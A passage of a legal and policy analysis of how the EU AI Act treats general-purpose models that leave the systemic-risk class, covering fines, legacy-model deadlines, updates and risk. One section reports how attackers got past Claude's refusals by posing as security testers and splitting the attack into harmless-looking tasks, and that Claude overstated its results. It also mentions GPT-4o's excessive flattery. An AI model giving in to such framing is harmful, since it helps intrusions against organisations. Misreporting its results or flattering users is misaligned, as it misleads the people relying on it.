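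On the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the power to demand compliance names Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, even for models still in the systemic-risk class. The Commission can require risk mitigation only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk", which it would struggle to justify for a model it had just removed from the class. Restriction, withdrawal and recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". A provider could still object that withdrawing a properly documented model outside the class is neither necessary nor appropriate.

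The European Commission can also order interim measures in urgent cases, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage, for example to health, and preliminary evidence that the provider has infringed the Act. If a declassified model were dangerous but its provider had met every duty that still applied, the Commission would have no infringement to cite. Designating the model again would restore the extra duties, but the Commission could use this power only after the provider broke one of them.

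Businesses that built products on a model can also complain through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which covers alleged infringements of Articles 53 to 55. They could use it to report that a provider had neglected its safety duties before the model left the systemic-risk class.

### Can the Commission fine a breach after the duties have ended?

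Article 101, as published on the European Commission's *Article 101* page, allows fines where a provider intentionally or negligently "infringed" the Act. The past tense covers a breach committed while the model was classified as posing systemic risk, and the article doesn't cancel liability when the model loses that classification. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher. If the preceding year is the one before the decision, a company whose turnover has grown since the breach faces a higher maximum.

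The European Commission is less likely to fine providers for breaches that ended before 2 August 2026. The duties already applied before then, but the Commission announced fines for providers "who are not fully compliant on that date", which suggests that it was more interested in continuing breaches.

A provider might rely on Article 49 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives offenders the benefit of a lighter penalty introduced after the offence. The argument would be strongest if the model was no longer classified as posing systemic risk because the Commission had raised the compute threshold. In *Paoletti* (2016), the Court of Justice rejected a related argument from people accused of helping Romanians enter Italy illegally before Romania joined the EU, because accession had changed the migrants' status but not the offence. A higher threshold would likewise reflect progress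 in AI, not a judgement that the earlier duties had been unnecessary. But it would change the legal rule, so the provider would have a somewhat better case than the defendants in *Paoletti*.

Under Article 10 of the implementing regulation, the European Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct continues or is repeated, the five years begin when it stops. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

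A request for information or for access to the model restarts the five-year limitation period, as does opening proceedings or inviting the provider to a structured dialogue. The period still cannot exceed ten years, not counting time during which a Commission decision is before the Court of Justice. A provider that ignores a new request about an old model commits a separate breach, which has its own five-year period.

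Declassification can therefore help the provider by starting the limitation period. If a provider never tested its model adequately, that breach ends at the latest when the duty to test ends. Withdrawal has a less certain effect. It ends a failure to monitor a model on the market, but a failure to report a known incident arguably continues until the provider sends the report.

The five-year time limit on fines is least helpful to a company that stops complying because it believes newer models have ended its model's systemic-risk status. Suppose the company stops all its Article 55 work on 1 January 2028 but keeps selling the model. If the status ended automatically, there is no breach to fine. If the status lasts until the Commission decides otherwise, the breach continues, and the five years do not start until it ends.

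## What applies to models released before 2 August 2025, and do updates change it?

Many overtaken models were released before 2 August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. Article 111(3) of the AI Act, as it appears on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* page, says providers of these models "shall take the necessary steps in order to comply" with the Act's obligations "by 2 August 2027". The rule covers both the ordinary duties of Article 53 and the extra ones of Article 55. It applies equally to models that are still among the best in 2027 and models that fell behind years earlier.

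Whether a model counts as a legacy model depends on when it first reached the EU market. A model launched in the United States in June 2025 and in the EU that September is not a legacy model. If a developer supplies its model only outside the EU, and a customer builds it into a product that it later sells in the EU, the European Commission treats the model as reaching the EU market on the date of that sale. A model from 2024 could therefore count as new in 2026.

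### A postponement or a duty to prepare?

Article 111(3) can be read in two ways. The provider of a legacy model may have no duties until 2 August 2027, or it may have to start preparing earlier so that it complies fully by that date.

Law firms mostly treat the rule as a postponement. Paul, Weiss writes that legacy models "will not need to comply until August 2, 2027", and Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025) gives the same interpretation. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) says only that providers of these models must comply "by" that date, which fits either interpretation.

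The best argument for a duty to prepare is the phrase "shall take the necessary steps". If the legislators had only wanted to postpone the duties, they could have written that these apply to legacy models from 2 August 2027, just as Article 113 sets later starting dates for other parts of the Act. In the Guidelines, the European Commission also offers to support providers "in taking the necessary steps", and it seems to expect them to start well before the deadline.

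The 2026 amendments give the other side some support. A new Article 111(4) requires providers of older systems that generate text, images, audio or video to "take the necessary steps in order to comply" with a labelling duty by 2 December 2026. Recital 38 of the Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), calls this a "transitional period" that gives providers time to adapt. The quoted wording should normally mean the same thing wherever it appears in Article 111, so the recital makes it hard to argue that providers of legacy models already owe the full duties, though they could still have some duty to adapt during the period.

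The difference hardly matters for fines before the deadline. A duty to prepare has no milestones, so the Commission would struggle to prove in early 2027 that a provider with months left had already breached it. The difference could matter more afterwards. A provider that asked for extra time in August 2027 because safety evaluations take months would have a weak excuse if the Act had required it to start two years earlier.

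### Why most older AI systems escape and older models do not

Article 111(2) sets a different rule for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, which the Act regulates more strictly because of how people use them. Most systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply (in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type) must comply only if their design changes significantly after that. The main exception is systems intended for public authorities. Providers and deployers of these systems must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

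According to recital 39 of the European Union amendments, the deciding date is when the first unit of a given type and model reached the market. The supplier may then keep selling identical units without new obligations, as long as the design does not change.

Under Article 111(3), a legacy model has to comply whether or not its provider ever changes it. Suppose a company has sold the same recruitment tool since early 2025, built on a language model from 2024. If nobody significantly changes the tool's design, it may stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely, but the provider of the language model must comply by August 2027. The rules probably differ because companies keep building new products on old models and need the documentation to do so.

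The legislators rewrote Article 111(2) and added Article 111(4) in 2026, but did not change the rule on legacy models. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the amendments neither suspend nor defer the obligations for general-purpose models. A model is therefore not permanently exempt just because of its age.

Article 111(3) is only weak evidence against the lapse reading. Almost every legacy model will be well behind the frontier by August 2027, so on that reading the deadline would hardly ever bring the extra duties into effect. But the article also covers the duties on documentation, copyright and the training summary, which apply to models of any rank, so it would still serve a purpose if the extra duties had lapsed.

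### What the Commission does not expect of legacy models

Companies that trained models in 2023 or 2024 may no longer know exactly what data they used. Under paragraph 111 of the European Commission's Guidelines, providers of legacy models do not have to retrain them, or make them "unlearn" material, where this is impossible for past actions, where some of the information about the training data is unavailable, or where retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. The provider must disclose and justify any such gap in its copyright policy and in its summary of the training content.

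Paul, Weiss explains that the Commission's template for the summary asks most providers to list the top 10% of internet domains by volume of data collected. A company that did not keep its crawling records cannot easily reconstruct this list three years later. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025) notes that the template makes a similar allowance for missing information.

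Paragraph 111 does not excuse a provider from the extra safety duties. Its conditions concern past actions and missing data, and the documents in which the provider explains the gaps are about copyright and training content. In 2027, a provider can still test a model from 2024 for dangerous capabilities, because the tests require only the model itself. If those tests revealed a serious risk, the provider could hardly use lost crawling records to justify leaving the model unchanged.

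### Does a late notification give legacy models a way out?

In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters that anyone can download. According to Meta's technical report, the company trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the threshold for the compute presumption. The Commission's rule of thumb for such models, six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, gives the same result.

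If Article 111(3) also postpones the notification, Meta does not have to notify the European Commission about this model until summer 2027. The Commission would then judge any rebuttal by the model's standing "at the time of notification", which could be three years after its release.

If the top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index keeps rising at its recent pace, Llama 3.1 405B will be at least 32 points behind the leader by June 2027. The model must score below 142.7, because OpenAI's o1 took the top spot with that score five months after Llama 3.1 405B came out. It would therefore not count among "the most advanced" models even if that group included every model within 20 points of the leader.

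The provider of a legacy model may therefore be able to wait to make its rebuttal until the model has fallen further behind the most advanced models. A company that launched a model in late 2025 that ranked as high at release had to notify the Commission while the model was still near that rank. Its rebuttal would probably have failed, and it has no express right to try again. This is an inference from Article 111(3) and paragraph 39 of the Guidelines, neither of which mentions rebuttals for legacy models.

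The main counter-argument is that the notification was due earlier. Article 52(1) gives a provider two weeks to notify from the moment its model meets the condition. Llama 3.1 405B had already passed the threshold when the duties began to apply. There are three possible due dates.

| When the notification was or is due | Reason | Effect on a rebuttal that the provider sends in June 2027 |
|---|---|---|
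| 16 August 2025 | The two weeks began when Chapter V began to apply, and Article 111(3) gives extra time only for the continuing duties | The notification is late, so the Commission could already have designated the model, and it might refuse to compare it with the models of 2027 |
| 2 August 2027 | Notification is one of the obligations with which the provider must comply by this date | The notification is on time, and the Commission compares the model with those of 2027 |
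| 16 August 2027 | The provider has no duties before 2 August 2027, so the two weeks begin then | The same |

The wording favours 2 August 2027. Article 111(3) refers to "the obligations laid down in this Regulation" without excluding notification, and it requires compliance by that date, so providers probably do not get another two weeks. The Commission's instructions also count against August 2025. Paragraph 115 of the Guidelines told providers to notify the Commission within two weeks of 2 August 2025 about models they meant to release after that date. It did not ask the same of providers whose models were already on the market.

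Even if the notification had been due in August 2025, Meta could have argued that Llama 3.1 405B was no longer among "the most advanced" models. It was over a year old by then, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released five days after the duties began to apply, scores 150.0, more than seven points higher. Whether that gap was enough would depend on how many models count as "the most advanced", but Meta's case would have been much stronger than in July 2024.

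The Commission could also rely on the word "exceptionally" in Article 52(2), the rule on rebuttals. If every provider of a model from before August 2025 could succeed in a rebuttal simply by waiting, success would no longer be exceptional for those models. However, Clifford Chance notes that the Code's safety chapter assumes only about 5 to 15 providers with systemic-risk models, so the Commission could examine each case on its merits.

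Equal treatment is also a problem. Two similar models, released in July and September 2025, could have different duties in late 2027 only because one provider had to notify the Commission two years before the other. A court might therefore refuse to let the older model's provider avoid the duties. It might equally require a new review of the newer model, which would better match the duties to the risks.

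A provider that wants to use this argument would benefit from filing early, because a pending rebuttal does not suspend the duties. If Meta filed in January 2027 and the Commission accepted the rebuttal by July, the extra duties would never take effect. Meta would have to comply with them if it waited until 2 August 2027 to file, from that day until the Commission told it that the rebuttal had been accepted. Filing early would also leave some months to prepare if the Commission rejected the arguments.

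The preparation would be considerable. The European Commission suggests that companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, carry out a "gap analysis" comparing their practices with the Code's requirements. Meta would have to do this for a three-year-old model.

Even after a successful rebuttal, Meta would have to provide both sets of documentation under Article 53. The open-source exemption does not apply because the Llama 3.1 licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission.

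### A model that its provider retires before the deadline

Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and released an upgraded version under the same name that October. It retired both from its own developer platform in October 2025, almost two years before the deadline for legacy models. Anthropic never published the model's parameters or training compute, but outside estimates put the compute above 10^25 FLOP.

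If Article 111(3) postpones the systemic-risk duties entirely, Anthropic never owed them for Claude 3.5 Sonnet while it was selling the model in the EU. Companies often replace a leading model within months, so they may retire it before the two-year transition ends. Early retirement can therefore have almost the same effect as a permanent exemption, which the Act does not provide for legacy models.

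It is less clear whether a provider must do anything in August 2027 about a model it no longer offers. The rule applies to models that "have been placed on the market" and does not require them to still be on sale. Read literally, it would require a company to notify the Commission of a model that no customer can use, document the model and publish a summary of its training data.

The European Commission offers a more sensible limit when it writes that Article 111(3) covers legacy models "throughout their entire lifecycle". If all use of a model ended in 2026, its lifecycle ended before the deadline, and most of the duties would serve no purpose. New documentation, for example, would not help anyone build products on the model.

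However, a company may still use a retired model internally. In November 2025 Anthropic also promised to preserve the parameters of its publicly released models as long as the company exists, so the duty to protect them might still apply from August 2027. The Guidelines do not discuss models that providers retire during the transition, so a company in this position would do well to ask the AI Office before the deadline.

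### When is an updated model still the same model?

Providers usually change a model while they sell it, by training it further, teaching it to use new tools or releasing a smaller, cheaper version. If each update created a new model, a model released before 2 August 2025 would lose its 2027 deadline at its first update.

In paragraph 23 of the Guidelines, the European Commission defines "model" broadly. A model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, which builds its general capabilities from a large amount of data. Everything the same provider later develops from this run, or has developed on its behalf, is part of the same model, both before and after release and regardless of the product's name.

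Orrick reports that under the Commission's stricter consultation draft, a provider's own modifications, including fine-tuning, could create a new model. According to Clifford Chance, earlier working documents set the threshold at a third of the original training compute. The final Guidelines keep that threshold only for changes by other companies.

According to Clifford Chance, a provider can argue that a model released before 2 August 2025 keeps its 2027 compliance deadline even if the provider modifies it after that date. The Guidelines support this argument more directly than the firm suggests, because their paragraph on these models refers back to the section on the model lifecycle. Only a new large pre-training run would clearly create a new model, and the provider would have to comply for that model at once.

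This could postpone the duties for some very capable models. Suppose a company finishes a pre-training run in spring 2025 and releases the model that June. In 2026 it spends heavily on further training and sells the result, which ranks among the best in the world, under a new name. Under the Commission's approach, this is still the June 2025 model, so the Act's extra duties, including evaluating systemic risks, are not due until August 2027.

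The reason for counting a provider's own updates as the same model also doesn't apply to models released before 2 August 2025. Normally, those updates remain supervised because the provider must already assess the model's risks throughout its lifecycle. Providers of these older models don't have that duty yet, so counting their updates as the same model leaves a gap in supervision of up to two years.

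A court could disagree with the Commission. Recital 97 says that models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models", without limiting this to changes by other companies. The Commission cites its general guide to EU product law, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. The Commission applies this principle to decide when another company becomes the provider of a modified model, but does not apply it to the original provider's own changes. But the Commission could hardly fine a company for following its Guidelines, so a challenge would more likely come through a private lawsuit.

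The definition of a large pre-training run also leaves some cases unclear, because it sets no minimum amount of compute or data. If a company trains a 2024 model on another five trillion tokens of general text, this could be further development of the old model or a new foundational run. The more the extra training resembles the original run in size and purpose, the weaker the company's claim to the 2027 deadline.

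#### Updates add to the compute total

Because all versions count as one model, their training compute adds up. If a provider trained a legacy model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, and spends another 3 × 10^24 on it in 2026, the total of 1.1 × 10^25 exceeds the threshold and the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. An old model can therefore enter the systemic-risk class for the first time while it is falling behind the frontier.

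The European Commission allows a 30% error in such estimates, so the original 8 × 10^24 could really have been as much as 1.04 × 10^25. A provider this close to the threshold should check its old records before training the model further.

Computation used to update this model probably counts towards its total, even though the model was already on sale. A provider might object that recital 111 counts only computation that improves a model "prior to deployment", but the provider also trains each update before deploying it, and the Commission expects companies to monitor the total over the model's entire lifecycle.

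The deadline for notifying the Commission of a legacy model that crosses the threshold in 2026 is less certain. Article 111(3) makes no exception for this case, so the provider could claim the 2027 deadline. But the transition is meant to give companies time to deal with models they had already built, and this provider chose to do the additional training after the rules applied. Notifying within two weeks would be safer. The provider could still argue in a rebuttal that its model had never been among the most advanced.

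#### Updates can bring a model back to the frontier

Further training can also make an old model much more capable. If an update in 2027 returned a legacy model to the frontier, its provider could no longer use the late-notification argument. On the lapse reading, the extra duties would then return without any decision, just as they had ended without one.

On the lapse reading, the broad definition of "model" also makes it harder for a company to end a model's extra duties by releasing a better successor. If the successor comes from the same pre-training run, the two are versions of one model. As long as the newest version matches the most advanced models, the whole model counts as matching them, including older versions the company still sells.

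Outsiders often cannot tell whether two versions of a model share a pre-training run, because companies seldom disclose this and product names are an unreliable guide. Anthropic, for example, has not said publicly whether the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet share one. A business that builds on an old version may therefore not know whether the law treats that version as a separate model, let alone whether it is still in the systemic-risk class.

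### What if another company modifies an old model?

When another company makes the changes, it becomes the provider of the modified model if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission treats the one-third limit only as an indication of such a change.

A third of Llama 3.1 405B's original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company would have to train the model on more than five trillion additional tokens to exceed that threshold. Fine-tuning on 60 billion tokens, already a large project for most companies, would take about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1% of that amount. The Commission expects few modifications to exceed the threshold at present.

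Who made the modification is not always obvious. Many providers let customers fine-tune a closed model through an online service without giving them the parameters. In a footnote, the Commission suggests that control over the parameters may be an important factor in deciding who made the change. If the original provider keeps that control, the changes may count as its own, and the result would remain part of the legacy model.

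A company that does exceed a third seems to lose the transition period. Clifford Chance reads the rules as applying immediately to a company that significantly changes a legacy model after 2 August 2025. If a company had modified Llama 3.1 405B on this scale in 2026, it would have had to meet the extra duties for its version immediately, while Meta had until August 2027 for the original.

Simmons & Simmons criticised this possibility shortly before the Commission published the Guidelines. It argued that all modified versions of a legacy model should have the same deadline as the original, since it would be "farcical" to regulate a small adjustment while the original model remained exempt. A company that modifies a model also depends on documentation that the original provider does not have to write until 2027. The firm warned that private parties could sue smaller companies over modified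 versions from August 2025, while the original was still protected.

The one-third criterion addresses much of this criticism because it excludes small adjustments. The Commission also limits the documentation of a modified model to the modification, but it does not limit the safety duties in the same way. A company that heavily modifies a systemic-risk legacy model must assess the risks of the whole modified model, possibly without any safety documentation for the original. The Guidelines also left enforcement dates and the treatment of existing models ambiguous, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

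#### Modifying a model that has left the class

The European Commission's criterion uses a fixed limit when a company modifying a model cannot know or estimate the original's training compute. The limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) otherwise. Oddly, this means the fixed limit falls to a hundredth of its previous level when the original model leaves the systemic-risk class.

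If a company spends 10^23 FLOP fine-tuning a downloadable model whose training compute it does not know, it becomes a provider only if the original model has left the systemic-risk class. If the Commission still presumed that the modified version had high-impact capabilities because the original was once in that class, the company would owe the full safety duties for a modest change to a model whose provider no longer owes them.

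The Commission cannot have intended this, and a company has a good argument against it. If the company knows that the original model entered the class because of its compute, it knows that this compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP. It can then estimate that the real limit is at least 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the much lower fixed limit should not apply. This argument fails if the Commission designated the original model for another reason, such as its number of users, because its compute might then have been far lower.

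A company that modifies a large model using more than a third of the original's compute must notify the Commission. But it can send a rebuttal with its notification, and the Commission will compare the modified model with the most advanced models at that time. If the modified model is far behind them, the company has a good chance of leaving the systemic-risk class. A provider that notified its own model when it was near the frontier does not get this opportunity, even if the two models are now equally outdated.

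## Do overtaken models still pose the risks the duties address?

Whether an outdated model should stay in the systemic-risk class depends partly on how dangerous it still is, and there are two ways to measure that. Its absolute risk is the harm that people could do with it or that it could cause by itself, and a competitor's new release doesn't reduce this. Its added risk is the harm that would not happen if people had to use something else, and this usually shrinks as better models appear.

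Suppose a criminal has a 5% chance of breaking into a company's network with a model from 2025 and a 20% chance with one from 2026. If the criminal can use either, taking the 2025 model off the market leaves the chance at 20%. The 2025 model's added risk is therefore zero, although its absolute risk is still 5%. If the extra duties are meant to control absolute risk, they should continue as the model ages, as on the ratchet reading, but if they are meant to control added risk, they should end at some point after better models appear, which is closer to the lapse reading.

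A model's added risk depends on what the alternatives will do for a criminal. If the 2026 model refuses to help with attacks and its provider bans suspicious accounts, the criminal may still prefer the 2025 model, which would then still add some risk. The 2025 model should therefore be compared with the best model that will help, often a downloadable one whose safeguards anyone can remove. Since downloadable models trail the best closed ones by months, a closed model's added risk from misuse probably falls some time after it is overtaken.

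If two companies sell equally capable models, each can argue that its own adds no risk while the other is on sale. Both could then drop their safeguards, leaving everyone worse off. The Code avoids this by requiring companies to compare their models with one whose risks are acceptable.

Absolute risk can also change while the model stays the same. In its early questions and answers, the European Commission wrote that the systemic-risk class may change with "potential societal adaptation to increasingly advanced models". For example, software companies can use newer models to find and fix weaknesses that an older one could exploit. People's vulnerability to a new pathogen is harder to reduce, so an old model's biological risks may last longer than its cyber risks.

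### What attackers did with a model from 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a serious misuse of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group was using it to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state, got into a handful of them. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, including mapping networks, writing code to exploit weaknesses, testing stolen passwords and sorting stolen data.

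Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such requests. The operators got around this by posing as employees of cybersecurity firms testing defences, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless.

Anthropic does not say which version of Claude the group used. Its newest Opus model at the time, Opus 4.1, was 17 points behind the leader on Epoch AI's index by June 2026. On the lapse reading, a model that far behind would have left the systemic-risk class unless the leading group of models was defined very broadly. But someone who got past its safeguards could still use it for the same work.

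The case does not show that attackers choose old models. Whichever version of Claude the group used was fairly new, and attackers who can choose will normally want a better model. Claude's output often overstated its results, for instance by listing passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check everything. A more reliable model would save them that effort. The account also comes from the company itself and contains no technical data that outsiders could use to check it.

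Anthropic noticed the campaign because of its sustained activity, and spent the next ten days investigating, banning accounts and warning the organisations affected. Other companies could not have done this, because only the provider and its hosting partners can see how customers use a closed model. If providers monitored only their newest models, attackers would have reason to switch to older ones. The case therefore supports continued monitoring of old models more than it supports repeating expensive capability tests.

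### Better tools for finished models

GTG-1002 used its own framework to connect Claude to mostly ordinary open-source security software. A model's capabilities therefore depend partly on software that other people write, possibly long after the model's release.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed five ways to improve finished models: teaching them to use tools, better prompting, scaffolding, generating several answers and selecting the best, and creating better data for further training. To compare the techniques, they estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same gain on a benchmark. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase.

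Kumar and Manning (2025) estimate in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, a fivefold gain makes up for about a year of growth, and a twentyfold gain for about two. The comparison is rough because newer models also benefit from better algorithms and data. Newer models can usually use the same tools too, so the old model becomes more capable without necessarily getting closer to the frontier. Better tools therefore raise the old model's absolute risk but may have little effect on its added risk.

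The estimates are also nearly three years old and come from a review of published results rather than new experiments. Developers now often train models before release to use tools and reason in steps, so outsiders may have less to add. The espionage campaign is more recent evidence that outside software still matters, but Anthropic did not measure how much the group's framework contributed to the result.

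Davidson and colleagues report that fine-tuning for such improvements typically uses less than 1% of the original training compute, far below the Commission's one-third criterion for modified models. A customer could therefore make an old model considerably more dangerous without acquiring any duties. Only the original provider would be responsible for the model's systemic risks, and if its duties had lapsed, nobody would be responsible unless the Commission designated the model.

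### Harm that depends on the number of users

Some harm comes from ordinary use rather than from attackers, and a model does not need to be among the best to cause it. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) examined such harm, mainly from bias, in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, written for the JRC. A chatbot's political slant may hardly matter in one conversation, but it could influence public opinion if millions of people use the same model. They consider these harms less severe than the worst risks from frontier models, because wide use alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, but "almost certainly materialising right now".

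A better model doesn't protect people who keep using the old one. For this kind of harm, the added risk falls only when users switch to a safer model.

People can stay attached to an old model for a long time, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024. The database that Kumar and Manning use puts the model's training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT but brought it back for paying customers within days because so many users complained. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

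By then GPT-4o was the subject of several lawsuits. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that the chatbot had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking help. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death. Other families and users filed similar suits in November, some about delusions rather than suicide. These are allegations, and it is hard to prove what part a chatbot played in a suicide.

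OpenAI acknowledged a related fault in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering and agreeable. This confirms a fault in one version, but not that the fault caused anyone's death.

GPT-4o was still the standard model in ChatGPT when Adam Raine died, although OpenAI's o1 had been ahead of it for months. If the allegations are true, a model that had fallen behind contributed to serious harm because so many people used it. Under a strict lapse reading, the extra duties would have ended while the model's reach was greatest. However, GPT-4o is a legacy model, so OpenAI may never have had these duties while the model was in ChatGPT.

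However, the extra duties may not suit such cases well. Röttger and colleagues point out that the draft of the Code they examined focused on risks from frontier capabilities and treated risks from wide use as secondary. Protecting stored parameters, for example, does not help a vulnerable user. Monitoring and incident reporting are more useful, because a provider needs to find out that its old model is harming people before it can change or retire the model.

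### A laboratory trial of mid-2025 models

Some evidence suggests that models from 2025 were less dangerous than their test results implied. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants attempted tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well. The companies' safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, were switched off.

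The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Only four people (5.2%) with access to the models completed all three, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The models may still have helped a little. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with access to them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the group with access was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to more than twice the chance of success.

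So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also did not require participants to obtain the materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one complete project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, partly because people keep building better tools around the models. They mention Biomni Lab, a specialised biology system that makes fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences, a task the models in the trial often got wrong.

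The trial tested novices, whereas the members of GTG-1002 were professionals who could recognise and correct Claude's mistakes. They also worked entirely on computers, where a model can do the work itself instead of explaining it to someone in a laboratory. A provider could reasonably cite the trial when assessing how much an old model helps novices in a laboratory, but it would need other evidence for expert users and for cyberattacks.

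Newer models have since overtaken every model in the trial, but the results do not really support ending duties when that happens. If these models gave novices little help in 2025, when they were among the best in the world, that would be a reason for lighter duties, or for a successful rebuttal, from the beginning. The trial also does not measure the added risk of any one model, because participants could switch between models from three companies. It compares a whole generation of models with the internet, while the added risk of an overtaken model also depends on how much help its successors provide.

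### How many old models would the Commission have to supervise?

Even if every old model poses some risk, the Commission cannot give all of them the same attention. In October 2026 it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Virkkunen said publicly that the EU had sufficient tools and that the Act's rules cover the lifecycle of models. But *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

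On the ratchet reading, the number of models to supervise only grows. Kumar and Manning forecast this number by estimating how much compute companies will use for training and how they will divide it between large and small models. The table gives their median forecasts, each with a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the true number. The yearly increase is the difference between one median and the next. The last column shows how many new models a moving threshold would cover if it stayed at a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far.

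| Year | Total above 10^25 FLOP by year-end | Increase over the year | New models caught by the moving threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 22 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 32 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 40 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 48 | 15 |

The total of 165 includes every model since 2023, however old, so it is not comparable with the 15 new models in 2028. A fairer comparison is between the 48 and the 15 models that would enter the class that year. The total under a moving threshold depends on how long each model stays in the class. If the largest training run grows four- to fivefold a year, a model that starts as the largest falls below a tenth of the new maximum after about a year and a half. Smaller models leave sooner. With about 15 new models a year, the class would contain at most about two dozen at a time, compared with 165 under a strict ratchet by the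 end of 2028.

The forecast fitted the data available when it appeared. Its median for the end of 2024 was 23 models, and Epoch AI had found 24. By mid-April 2025 the count had reached about 30, and the same pace for the rest of the year would have brought it to about 45, the forecast's median for the end of 2025. But that is only a few months of evidence, and the trend could have changed since. If more developers train as efficiently as DeepSeek did with V4-Pro, fewer new models will cross the threshold than the forecast assumes.

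Kumar and Manning stress that their totals do not forecast how many models the Act will cover. Some models never reach the EU market, and some generate only images or video and may not count as general-purpose. The Commission's broad definition of "model" should reduce the legal total further, because related versions count only once. But the database leaves out less prominent models, which lowers their totals.

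The amount of work each additional model creates varies. An unchanged model whose provider follows the Code may need no regular report updates and little attention from the AI Office. The burden would be much greater if the Commission wanted to check each old model itself.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, wants regulators to concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models. She said this in Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, days after news that an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. This would be a sensible way to set priorities, but regulators could do it without ending the duties for older models. These providers also sell many of the older models, so the AI Office could ask about their newest and older models in one inquiry.

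### Proposals for ageing models

Several proposals would change which models stay in the class. Some come from the studies that outside experts wrote for the JRC. The JRC expects these studies to inform policy under the Act, but they do not represent the Commission's position.

#### A moving compute threshold

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest reviewing the compute threshold twice a year with advice from experts and raising it to 10^26 FLOP. They expect the present threshold to cover too many models, including earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk. They also describe a threshold tied to the largest known training run, like the one in the last column of the table. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 24 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026, less than a third of the number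 above 10^25.

The main objection is that a moving threshold makes sense only if a model's danger depends on its distance from the frontier. If danger depends instead on what the model can do, a larger training run elsewhere is no reason to remove it from the systemic-risk class. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the choice between fixed and moving thresholds depends partly on which view of danger is correct.

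A defender of the moving threshold can reply that the Commission could still designate a dangerous old model individually. The threshold would only determine which models the Commission examines by default, and it has to limit that number somehow. This works if the Commission notices the danger in time, but it would have less information about the model once the provider no longer had to evaluate it or report incidents.

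A moving threshold could also be unstable, because one company's very large training run might free many competitors' models from the obligations at once. The JRC study suggests making the threshold more robust by basing it on the general trend in frontier training compute instead of a single run.

#### A capability threshold

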